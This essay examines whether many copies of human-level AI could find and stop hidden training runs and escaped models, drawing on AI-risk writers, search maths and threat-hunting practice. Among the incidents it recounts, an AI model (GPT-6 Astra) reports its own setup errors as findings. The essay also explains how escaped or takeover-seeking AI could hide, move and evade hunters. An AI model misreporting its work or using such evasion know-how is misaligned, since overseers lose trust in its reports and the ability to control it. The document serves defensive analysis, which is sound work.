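# Could many copies of human-level AI detect and stop rogue AI development?

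## The proposal and what it would have to achieve

Rogue AI development means building or running powerful AI outside the control of anyone accountable for it. A laboratory might secretly train a forbidden model, or a model might escape its developer's control and keep running on computers it was not authorized to use. Since about 2022, several writers on AI risk have suggested using AI to find such projects and help stop them. In the modest version of this proposal, the AI need only be as capable as a skilled person. Thousands of copies could work faster than people and without rest, which might be enough to catch dangerous projects before they do serious harm.

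By late 2026, OpenAI was working on a small version of this. It had overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI guard that monitors other models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Searching the whole world for projects whose owners are hiding them is a much larger job than monitoring a company's own agents. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that even the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do.

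### Copies, weights and the two targets

Human-level AI means AI about as good as a skilled professional at the relevant work, though better at some parts and worse at others. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, says "human-level-ish" because its abilities are uneven in this way. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 podcast interview, he describes systems that match human abilities without greatly exceeding them.

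A trained model consists of its weights, a large file of numbers. Training the model to produce this file takes far more computing power than running a copy, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies as their computers can handle. The AIs hunting for rogue development would be copied this way, but a thief who stole the weights, or a model that escaped with them, could make many copies too. Adding copies also helps only up to a point, because copies resemble one another more closely than the members of any human team do, and what one overlooks the others will probably overlook too.

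The AI copies would have to look for hidden training runs and escaped models. A hidden training run is the training of a powerful model that breaks a rule or agreement and that its owners conceal from the people who enforce it. The term therefore applies only where a relevant law or treaty exists. An escaped model is a model running on computers that its developer does not control or does not know about. This excludes models whose developers deliberately published the weights, although those could cause similar trouble.

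Full escape had apparently not happened by October 2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes between breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of containment, full escape and insider infiltration. It counts only the first two as having already occurred. Any estimate of how well hunters would do against a fully escaped model must therefore rely on evidence from related cases.

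The two targets have to be found and stopped in different ways. A large training run uses many chips for a long time, and if inspectors shut it down early enough, there is no finished model to find. An escaped model may need only enough hardware to run a single copy, and deleting it from one machine achieves little if the weights are also stored on another.

### Speed and numbers are not quality of thought

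Having a million tireless investigators is different from having an investigator nobody can fool, and a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014) helps to keep the two apart. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects working together. In the EA Forum's version of Bostrom's definition, the group must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and also thinks better, so it can do tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals.

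Many fast copies of a human-level model have advantages in speed and numbers. They also don't tire, which adds working hours but no new ideas. None of these advantages improves the quality of any single copy's thinking.

How much that matters depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. More workers help when a job splits into pieces they can do separately, though communication between the pieces reduces the gain. Human groups compensate because their members know different things and approach a problem differently, but copies of one model mostly lack that variety.

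Some of the search can be divided among copies. With ten thousand data centres, for example, a different copy could read the records of each one. But if someone has disguised a training run so well that no skilled investigator would recognise it from its records, however long they looked, adding more investigators of the same skill will not help much. They may find some other trace, such as a careless invoice, which is a real advantage of searching everywhere. They still would not recognise the run from the disguised records.

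Bostrom adds that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so enough human-level copies might develop a cleverer system. If they did, the AIs looking for rogue development would no longer be human-level, and whoever ran them would have to work out how to keep the cleverer system safe.

### Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Christiano

Karnofsky (2022) sets out the hopeful case at greatest length, in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* He imagines a cautious company that develops very powerful AI slightly ahead of its rivals. Its safe systems could patch security holes before dangerous systems exploit them, and the company could give governments and other firms tools to watch for dangerous activity. With a suitable government as partner, the AI could also detect violations of the rules. Karnofsky says the safe systems, together with the people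 and resources behind them, must be at least as powerful in aggregate as the unsafe ones, and he expects the level of power this requires to keep changing.

That December, Karnofsky (2022) gave two parts of the plan their current names in *Racing through a minefield*. "Global monitoring" is a worldwide, state-led effort to identify reckless AI projects and prevent them from deploying dangerous systems. "Defensive deployment" means holding AI back until it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then deploying it with some urgency to help contain the AI that less careful developers build. AI might do part of the monitoring and even interfere with the projects it finds.

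The proposal relies on institutions as well as AI copies. In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), Karnofsky imagines an agency, anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty body, that tracks the most advanced projects and tries to censure or shut down dangerous ones. If milder measures failed, the agency would urge governments to suppress those projects through cyberattacks or a credible threat of military force. In the 2025 interview, he also discussed technology for detecting and stopping dangerous AI behaviour "in the wild", much like antivirus software.

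A few months before Karnofsky's first post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field that studies how to control very capable AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no plan of this sort can succeed. In his view, suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the first actor becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five more will be able to. The leading actors could delay this by all holding back, but to prevent it they would have to halt hardware and software progress worldwide. Building a weak, harmless system would not help either, because someone else would build a strong one six months later. He concluded that somebody has to carry out a "pivotal act" large enough to stop everyone else. His stand-in example is "burn all GPUs" (the chips used to train AI), which he does not recommend but offers as a mild overestimate of how much power the act would take.

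A pivotal *weak* act would be an act of that size that a system too weak to be dangerous could carry out. Yudkowsky writes, "There are no pivotal weak acts." He argues that people cannot stop all the other projects today because their opponents are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. They would have to rely on a system that can do things they could not work out themselves, and nobody could call such a system safe on the grounds that it is weak. Its developers also could not train it by trial and error on the real task, because the rest of the world would notice the early failures.

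The argument is weakest where it infers from "people cannot do this now" that "it needs abilities people do not have". People know how to do many things that they do not have enough staff to do, such as reading every log from every large data centre every day. Copies could fill a shortage of competent labour, but they would help much less if the obstacle to stopping rogue projects is that no investigator knows what to look for, or that the countries concerned refuse inspection. Even if the obstacle is labour, Yudkowsky has a decent answer, because the opponents can run copies too, and the extra labour may then cancel out.

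*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), by Seth Herd, takes a position between the two. Herd assumes that AI improves fairly slowly and that its makers keep control of it. Such AI could not melt the world's chips, so it would have to sabotage existing projects by hacking their software and then keep up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. Herd thinks this could fail or escalate to nuclear war, but he lists surveillance by a loose coalition of cooperating AIs as one of the few ways out.

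Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the search for one pivotal act is misguided, because AI that does what its developers intend can lower the danger in many smaller ways, none of which has to be enough on its own. It can speed up safety research and produce convincing demonstrations that unsafe AI is dangerous. It can also use up what he calls the "free energy" that an unsafe AI would have needed to grow explosively, which might include unpatched software and easy profits.

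Karnofsky leans the same way in *Success without dignity* (2023), which credits conversations with Christiano. He pictures safe human-level systems that greatly outnumber unsafe ones and use that advantage to push for standards and monitoring, which keep the unsafe ones rare. He acknowledges three objections: AI may far surpass its supervisors before safe systems are in the majority, human-level ability may be hard to get without dangerous aims, and attack may be so much easier than defence that even a heavily outnumbered AI wins. He gives each a probability below 50%. But if the three were independent and each had a 40% chance of being right, there would be only a 22% chance that all were wrong, though the plan could survive one of them being right.

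### Five links

Finding and stopping rogue AI involves several jobs. For example, if a company trains a forbidden model in a rented warehouse, several things have to happen before anyone stops it.

1. **Gathering signals.** Somebody has to collect telemetry, meaning the logs and measurements that computers, networks and power meters produce, along with things like chip sales and tips from staff. A copy cannot read a meter to which nobody has given it access.
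2. **Sifting them.** The warehouse is one entry among a great many heavy users of electricity. A detector's hit rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Numbers and speed help most at this stage.
3. **Judging the case.** Is the flagged site training a forbidden model, or running something legal that looks much the same from outside? Quality of thought counts for more here, and so do shared errors.
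4. **Deciding to act.** Someone with the authority to do so must accept the finding and order a response, possibly against a powerful company or a foreign state.
5. **Stopping the project.** That may mean cutting the power, seizing the chips or deleting the weights wherever they have spread.

Copies could do most of the sifting and a good part of the judging by themselves, but they depend on permission for the other steps. The reading guide to Bostrom gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. The shop can react as fast as a single employee can, but only because the company worked out its procedures months or years earlier and doesn't have to think the problem through again. A government that receives a warning at machine speed but has no plan ready will still take as long to decide as governments usually do.

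### How high the standard is

All five links have to work. If each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Nearly one rogue project in four would get through, even though each link looks good when the system's managers test it separately.

Repeated attempts also make it harder to catch every project. If the system has a 90% chance of catching any given project, its chance of catching ten independent projects in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Yudkowsky's point about the growing number of capable actors is relevant here because the defenders' success depends on the total number of attempts as well as the odds of catching each one. The table combines the two effects.

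| Each link works | Chance of stopping one project | Chance of stopping all ten | Average number of attempts up to the first miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 8% | 4 |
| 97% | 86% | 22% | 7 |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 20 |
| 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 100 |

A 90% chance of stopping all ten requires each link to fail at most about twice in a thousand cases. Few human institutions that depend on judgement and political consent are anywhere near that reliable.

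The assumption of independence can err in either direction. If the hunters share a blind spot, their misses are correlated, so they may catch all ten projects when nobody exploits it and miss all ten when somebody learns of it. A slow project, however, gives them more than one chance to find it. A search with a 10% chance of success each week has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 26 weeks, if each week's search is independent of the others. Having a thousand copies reread the same power records does not add a thousand independent searches, but a new informant or a newly opened set of records might provide one.

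### When partial success is worth having

Ideally, hunters would catch every project, but Karnofsky wrote in the minefield post that a partial version "could buy time". The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how much. With two attempts a year and nobody hunting, the first dangerous project succeeds after about six months. If hunters stop 90% of projects, the first success comes, on average, at the tenth attempt, after five years. That is a useful delay, even though a 90% hit rate can't guarantee that every project is stopped. The delay is shorter if attempts become more common. If they start at two a year and double annually, the tenth comes during the third year.

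Yudkowsky agrees that restraint delays the deadline but disagrees about whether delay saves anyone, which depends on what people do with the extra time. Karnofsky thinks that even a few months of work by human-level AI could transform safety research and produce ways to enforce agreements between parties who do not trust each other. Delay is also worth more the longer AI stays near human level, because human-level AIs policing rogue systems will eventually face more capable ones. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, points to how quickly AI can pass human level, citing the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing to beating any human in three days. But Go is a closed game in which a program can score its own play, and most work lacks such quick and certain feedback. Karnofsky said in the 2025 interview that two and a half years had already passed with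 AI that was capable enough to study but not so capable that nobody could catch it misbehaving. In the 2023 essay, he had allowed that mere months might separate human-level AI from something far stronger.

Imperfect hunting can also reduce the number of attempts, because developers who expect to lose their chips and money have less reason to start. This deterrence does little against people who do not believe in the danger or think they will not get caught. It may also fail against an escaped model, which may have nothing to lose.

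The value of partial success depends mostly on how much damage one missed project can do. If it can cause an irreversible catastrophe, as Yudkowsky believes, the defenders can only delay that outcome. If the damage is limited and the defenders can still find the project later, every catch helps, and Karnofsky's remark that the side with 90% of the resources usually wins becomes relevant. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, wrote in a comment under *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that defensive technology should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". The two efforts help each other, since a missed project can do less harm when computers and laboratories are better protected. Missing one project in ten might be tolerable with strong enough protection, but if any miss is fatal, even the bottom row of the table leaves a one-in-ten chance of disaster over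 ten attempts.

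## What speed, numbers and tirelessness each add

The number of AI investigators depends on how many chips the defenders have and how much of a chip each copy uses. A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one chip can produce tokens for several copies at once. The size of the force is therefore

copies = (chips × tokens per second per chip) ÷ (tokens per second per copy)

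Suppose the defenders have 100,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and each copy writes 100 tokens per second. That much computing power would be under 1% of the world's supply, since the research group Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

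The number of tokens per chip is harder to estimate because the leading companies do not publish it, but two figures give a rough range. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that about 1,800 of its chips, an export version of the H100, generated 168 billion tokens in a day. That is about 1,070 tokens per second per chip, enough for nearly eleven copies.

The other figure comes from what customers pay. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of benchmarks, or about $35 per running hour. DeepSeek valued its chips at $2 an hour each, and at that rate $35 rents about 18 chips for an hour. Unless Anthropic sells at a loss, a copy of Fable 5.2 should not need more than about 18 chips.

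| Basis | Copies on 100,000 H100-equivalents | Cost per copy-hour | Full-time workers supplying the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 at list price | 5,650 | $35 | 24,000 |
| DeepSeek's 2025 throughput | 1.07 million | $0.19 | 4.5 million |

The last column assumes that a copy works all 168 hours of the week and a person works 40, so one copy works as many hours as 4.2 people.

The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 200. DeepSeek's model was much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and its users mostly sent short requests. An investigator working with a month of logs in its context needs far more memory, so each chip can run fewer copies. For copies good enough to do a professional's work, the Fable 5.2 estimate is probably closer. But Anthropic's list price also has to cover its profit and the cost of training, so the real number of copies could well be several times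 higher.

The lower estimate of 24,000 full-time searchers would add less than half a percent to the world's cybersecurity workforce, which ISC2, an association of security professionals, put at 5.5 million in 2024. That percentage understates how much such a very large team would add, because most of those 5.5 million people maintain defences or check compliance, and few search for hidden intruders.

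The copies would not be especially cheap, however. The median American information security analyst earned about $60 an hour in 2024, so a copy at $35 an hour would save less than half the wage, and somebody would still have to check its work. Companies already pay for AI labour on this scale. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At $35 an hour, that would pay for almost three copies running around the clock.

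### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions

Karnofsky arrived at a far larger number in a 2022 essay, where he argued that AI no cleverer than people could still defeat all of humanity. He assumed that the first human-level AI would appear around 2036, take 10^30 computing operations to train and need 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing the training operations by the operations needed per second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time for one copy. Whoever trained the model could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each with the same amount of computing. Karnofsky compares this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

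His assumption about running costs is close to the DeepSeek row of the table. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, enough to run ten copies under his assumption. His total is much higher because he assumes far more hardware. Performing 10^30 operations in a year would take about 32 million H100s running at full capacity, roughly twice what Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025.

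One reader asked how a developer that had spent 99% of its budget on training could afford to run the copies. Karnofsky answered that a developer able to raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked. A longer reply put the cost of the training run at $10 trillion at 2021 rates, about a tenth of the world's yearly output. Its author doubted that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, and expected rivalry between the United States and China to divert much of the hardware to military work. The author still found an AI takeover plausible, because they thought the argument did not need such large numbers.

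If that many copies could defeat humanity, perhaps they could also defend it. Karnofsky's reasoning gives this some support, since he writes that "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." In his scenario the copies win by earning money, doing research, recruiting human helpers and eventually building weapons. Defenders with as many copies could do the same, mostly in the open.

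Searching favors the attackers, because the defenders have to find every base and the attackers need only one that nobody shuts down. Karnofsky suggests that such a base might look like a group of people renting servers to run trading strategies. The scenario also puts most of the world's AIs on the attacking side, including many that people were counting on for help, so it can't show what would happen if those copies stayed loyal. Whether they would stay loyal is a separate problem.

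The converse argument works better in a second scenario in the same essay, where people have kept human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers. A single escaped copy then has to break into servers and find human allies before it has numbers of its own. Karnofsky describes this world in the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", where the tinder is computing power that an escaped AI could rent or steal. Defenders who detect the escape early would greatly outnumber it, and if their own copies already occupy much of the hardware, less is left for it to take. Large numbers are therefore a good reason to expect defenders to win an open contest against a small opponent, but a weaker reason to expect them to find a hidden one.

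### Speed and waiting

A copy that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, while a person speaks two or three. An investigation as a whole speeds up much less, because investigators spend a lot of it waiting. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the equivalent point about computers in 1967. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up of the whole job is

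S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a hypothetical case, investigating a suspected hidden training run takes 30 days. Analysts read and think for 10 of those days and spend the other 20 waiting for a judge to sign a warrant, an inspector to reach the site and a power company to send its monthly readings. The share of the time that faster thinking can shorten, p, is therefore one third. Copies that think ten times as fast would cut the investigation to 21 days, and copies that think a hundred times as fast would cut it to 20.1. Even instant thought would leave the 20 days of waiting, so the speed-up can never exceed a factor of 1.5.

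Speed helps much more when a cloud company searches its own servers, because the logs arrive live and waiting might take up only 5% of the time. Thinking ten times faster would then make the search 6.9 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster would make it 16.8 times faster. Speed therefore helps most when the defenders already hold the records, which is more likely with an escaped model on a cooperating company's machines than with a secret project in a country that refuses inspection.

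While one case waits, the copies can work on others, so they finish more cases a month, but no single case ends sooner. The extra cases may even delay each other. For example, inspectors who can visit 20 sites a month will keep up with 15 requests a month, but if faster analysis produces 150 a month, the backlog grows by 130 every month. Most ways to shorten the wait are institutional, such as warrants agreed in advance or power meters that report every minute.

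The best models are also slower in practice than their writing speed suggests. In the measurements that O'Shei cites, Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to produce its first token, and O'Shei thinks it suits overnight analysis better than time-sensitive work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic offers 2.5 times the speed at double the price per token. A fast copy would cost five times as much per hour, about $177, for 2.5 times the work. That might be worth paying while a model is copying itself from server to server, but there is little point during the twenty-day wait for a warrant.

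### Searching with more copies

During the Second World War, the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked on the US Navy's search for submarines. He derived a formula for the chance P that searchers moving at random will find a target:

P = 1 − exp(−nwvt/A)

Here n is the number of searchers, w the width of the strip each can watch, v their speed, t the time they spend and A the area where the target may be. The total area they sweep, including any part they sweep more than once, is nwvt, and dividing it by A gives the coverage. The exponential comes from treating the sweep as N small patches, each of area a and placed at random. Each patch misses the target with probability 1 − a/A, so all of them miss with probability (1 − a/A)^N, which approaches exp(−Na/A) as the patches get smaller. At a coverage of 1, the searchers have swept an area equal to the whole region, but they have only a 63% chance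 of success because their paths overlap.

The formula also applies to searching records if A is the number of accounts to check, v is the number a copy reads per hour, and w, instead of a width, is the probability that a copy recognises the trace when it reads the right account. Suppose an escaped model is using one of ten million accounts at a cloud company, and a copy takes six minutes to read each account and always recognises the trace (w = 1). The table shows what different numbers of copies, at $35 an hour each, achieve in a week of random searching.

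| Copies | Coverage | Chance of finding the model | Gain from the last 5,650 copies | Cost of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,650 | 0.95 | 61% | 61 points | $34 million |
| 11,300 | 1.90 | 85% | 24 points | $67 million |
| 16,950 | 2.85 | 94% | 9 points | $101 million |
| 22,600 | 3.80 | 98% | 4 points | $134 million |

The fourth group of copies costs as much as the first but adds only about a seventeenth as much to the chance of success. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which become more likely with each account the copies read.

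Copies should be able to do better than this, because they can share a list and avoid reading an account twice. With no overlap, the first 5,650 copies would have a 95% chance of success instead of 61%. But this assumes the target stays in one place. If an escaped model keeps moving, it can enter an account that the copies have just cleared, and the random formula is then more accurate.

Speed, numbers and tirelessness are interchangeable in this formula, since doubling n, v or t has the same effect. If both read at the same rate, replacing an analyst who works a 40-hour week with a copy that never stops has the same effect as hiring 3.2 more analysts. If the recognition term w falls to 0.5, the first group's chance drops from 61% to 38%, and doubling the number of copies would restore it. But if the owners have disguised the trace so well that no copy recognises it, w and P are both zero,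 however many copies search.

Shrinking A can also take far fewer resources than adding copies. If a cloud company could rule out all but 10,000 of its accounts because the rest never use enough chips to run the model, coverage would rise as much as it would with a thousand times more copies.

### Shared errors

Defenders might try to make up for poor judgement by having many copies review the same case and combining their verdicts. How much this helps depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Then n reviewers are worth only

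n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Independent errors tend to cancel out as the group grows, but whatever the errors have in common remains, so the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 10 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

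At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two independent reviewers, and the last 990 of them add almost nothing.

Copies can share a serious weakness even when the correlation between their detections is low. Suppose one rogue project in ten uses a disguise that no copy can recognise, and each copy has an independent 50% chance of spotting any of the others. The correlation between two copies is only about 0.09. Ten copies together would catch nearly all of the undisguised projects, or about 90% of the total. A million copies would do no better than 90%, and the rate would fall to zero once all rogue developers learned which disguise works and used it.

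Measurements suggest that language models often share errors, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs were different. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them.

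These studies used test questions with known answers, so they do not give a value of ρ for investigations. Copies of one model should share even more errors than two different models do, although randomness in how a model chooses words makes the copies differ a little.

People share errors too. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote software to the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. So adding people to a team also helps less than it would if their errors were independent, although defenders can make the team more varied by hiring someone with an unusual background.

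Mixing models should help, though perhaps not by much. If copies of one model have a correlation of 0.5 and copies of different models have a correlation of 0.3, then a large group drawn equally from five models is worth 2.9 independent reviewers, compared with two if all the copies come from one model. If the correlation between models were only 0.1, the group would be worth 5.6. The figures above suggest that the best models are not that different.

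Mixing models also means using some that are worse than the best one. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin, Xia and Jin, 2025) found that combining several answers from the single best model usually beat combining answers from different models, by an average of 3.8% across several benchmarks. That result concerns the quality of ordinary answers. When hunting for rogue AI development, a slightly weaker model might still be worth including if it detects a disguise that the best one misses.

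Checking a new kind of evidence may add more independence than using a new model. For example, a copy that reads customs data on chip purchases does not depend on power records.

### Working without rest

People are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Human searchers would face this problem too, since rogue AI projects would be even rarer than the jumps. Defenders using AI can avoid it by starting a fresh copy for each log, so that the ten-thousandth log gets the same attention as the first.

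AI models find long tasks harder. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models in early 2025 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

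OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), some of the best evidence on real work, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks with no human help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand to the agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

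This decline with length doesn't look much like fatigue. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, so that its success rate would halve each time the task grew by some fixed length. If that were true of OpenAI's agents, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply 21% on six-hour tasks (0.46²), but they succeeded on 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours.

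Figures for short tasks support the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from OpenAI's data that its agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes, whereas an extrapolation from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours. At a constant failure rate, agents that succeed 80% of the time at 12 minutes would succeed less than 4% of the time at three hours. A higher success rate than that could mean that the agents fail at certain kinds of task whatever the length, but it could also mean that researchers hand over only the long tasks they expect to go well. Naam has little data on Anthropic's models, and some of the tasks at OpenAI may have been impossible.

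Success rates vary widely by task. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is closer to the hunters' work, so 79% is encouraging. But the people running those training runs wanted the agents to find problems, while the owners of a hidden run would try to avoid detection.

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, including some that required judgement. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models in the October 2026 round met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The models were better at clearly defined jobs such as data analysis than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as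 a key finding about the models. An AI investigator that made the same kind of mistake could treat readings from a broken power meter as evidence that a data centre was idle.

Results from the following month were more mixed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two of Anthropic's models matched a hired contractor at analysing a data centre, which is close to what a search for hidden training runs would require. In research tasks, though, the models tended to rely on their first attempt, and an investigator that does this might accept a false explanation prepared by the suspect.

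One remedy is to have several copies attempt the same case from scratch. If each had an independent 46% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 84% of the time. Shared errors would lower that figure, and somebody would still have to recognise which attempt was right. Another copy may not be the best judge, since Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

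## How threat hunting works and how well AI does it

Threat hunting means searching a network for intruders that automatic alarms have missed. It is the existing job most similar to looking for an escaped model, and researchers have tested AI on it. It is less similar to looking for hidden training runs, because a company that trains a forbidden model on its own chips hasn't broken into anyone's network.

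### One hunt from start to finish

A hunt begins with a hypothesis that the hunter can check, such as "Somebody has planted a web shell on our public web server." "Somebody has broken in" would be too vague. A web shell is a page that carries out commands for anyone who knows its address, and it leaves traces in predictable places, so the hunter knows where to look. APT27, a hacking group that security companies link to China, used one in 2019. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that intrusion in *APTInvestBench* as a set of artificial logs for testing AI investigators.

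The hunter then chooses which telemetry to search. The web server's log lists page requests, records on each computer show which program created which file, and network records show which machines exchanged data. Wang, Li and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by measuring, across ten reconstructed attacks, the largest share of the attackers' actions that any investigator could establish from the available logs. The share was 97.3% with every kind of log, 85.3% with only the records from the computers, and 37.3% with only network records. It was 65.3% when only the last few hours of logs were kept.

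The APT27 logs contain about 166,000 records, of which about 84 belong to the attack. A hunter searches the logs with database queries instead of reading them from top to bottom. For example, a query might list every request that sent data to a page the server did not have a week earlier.

When a search returns a promising result, the hunter investigates further. In one run, an AI agent started from a suspicious web request and found a later request from the same address for a page called error2.aspx. Server records showed that w3wp.exe, the program that answers web requests on Microsoft servers, had created the page. This was suspicious because pages normally come from a developer or an installer. The agent traced the programs that ran afterwards and found that one had opened an encrypted outbound connection. In a larger network, the hunter would also check which other machines the server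 had logged in to and repeat the search on each, because intruders usually move on from the first machine they control.

Before raising the alarm, the hunter has to rule out innocent explanations. For example, the agent set aside a nearby certificate check because it was unrelated to the attack. Confirming an attack often requires combining records that prove little separately. One record may identify a file's creator only by a number, while another links that number to a program. About 70% of the attackers' actions took at least two records to confirm.

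Finally, the hunter writes a detection rule, such as one that raises an alarm whenever w3wp.exe creates a new page. Ordinary software can then apply the rule to every server with almost no extra effort, so the hunter needs to discover each trick only once. AI already seems good at this step. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that drafted rules from threat reports with 92% precision (the share of its answers that were right) and 98% recall (the share of the right answers that it found). For a detector, recall is the same as the hit rate.

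### Why behaviour is a better clue than an address

A rule that describes what intruders do lasts longer than one that lists their files or addresses. Security software often recognises a malicious file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, but changing a single byte produces a completely different hash. Attackers can also rent a new internet address within minutes. They would find it much harder to stop logging in, running commands and copying data, because those are the things they came to do. In 2013 the security specialist David Bianco ranked clues by how much trouble defenders cause an attacker by learning to recognise them, with hashes at the bottom and behaviour at the top.

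MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of such behaviour called ATT&CK. It groups behaviour by tactic, meaning the intruder's immediate goal, and lists techniques for reaching each goal. For instance, planting a web shell is technique T1505.003, under the tactic "persistence" (keeping access to a system). Hunters draw hypotheses from the catalogue's more than 200 techniques. AI copies could easily divide the work by each looking for a different technique.

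ATT&CK describes what earlier intruders did, so a new method may have no entry. Legitimate behaviour can also look like an intruder's. Administrators run commands on remote machines just as intruders do, and an employee on a business trip may log in from an unfamiliar country with a new phone. So although a rule based on behaviour is harder to evade than a list of hashes, it tends to raise more false alarms.

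### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between when an intruder gets in and when the victim finds out. In the intrusions that Google's incident-response company Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median dwell time was 11 days, down from 416 in 2011. Of the victims, 57% first learned of the intrusion from outsiders. These included police, security companies, and the attackers themselves, who were usually demanding a ransom.

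The median time to discover an intrusion was five days when the attackers announced themselves (for example, with a ransom note), ten days when the victim's own staff found it, and 26 days when another outsider did. A rogue AI project has no reason to announce itself, so the overall median makes finding one look easier than it would be.

Spies are a better comparison. In September 2025 Google described a spying campaign that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM. The intruders stayed in victims' networks for an average of 393 days. If the chance of discovery is the same every day, that average implies only a 37% chance of finding such an intruder within six months. Even this may be optimistic, because the average can include only intruders who were eventually found.

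### Why most alarms are false

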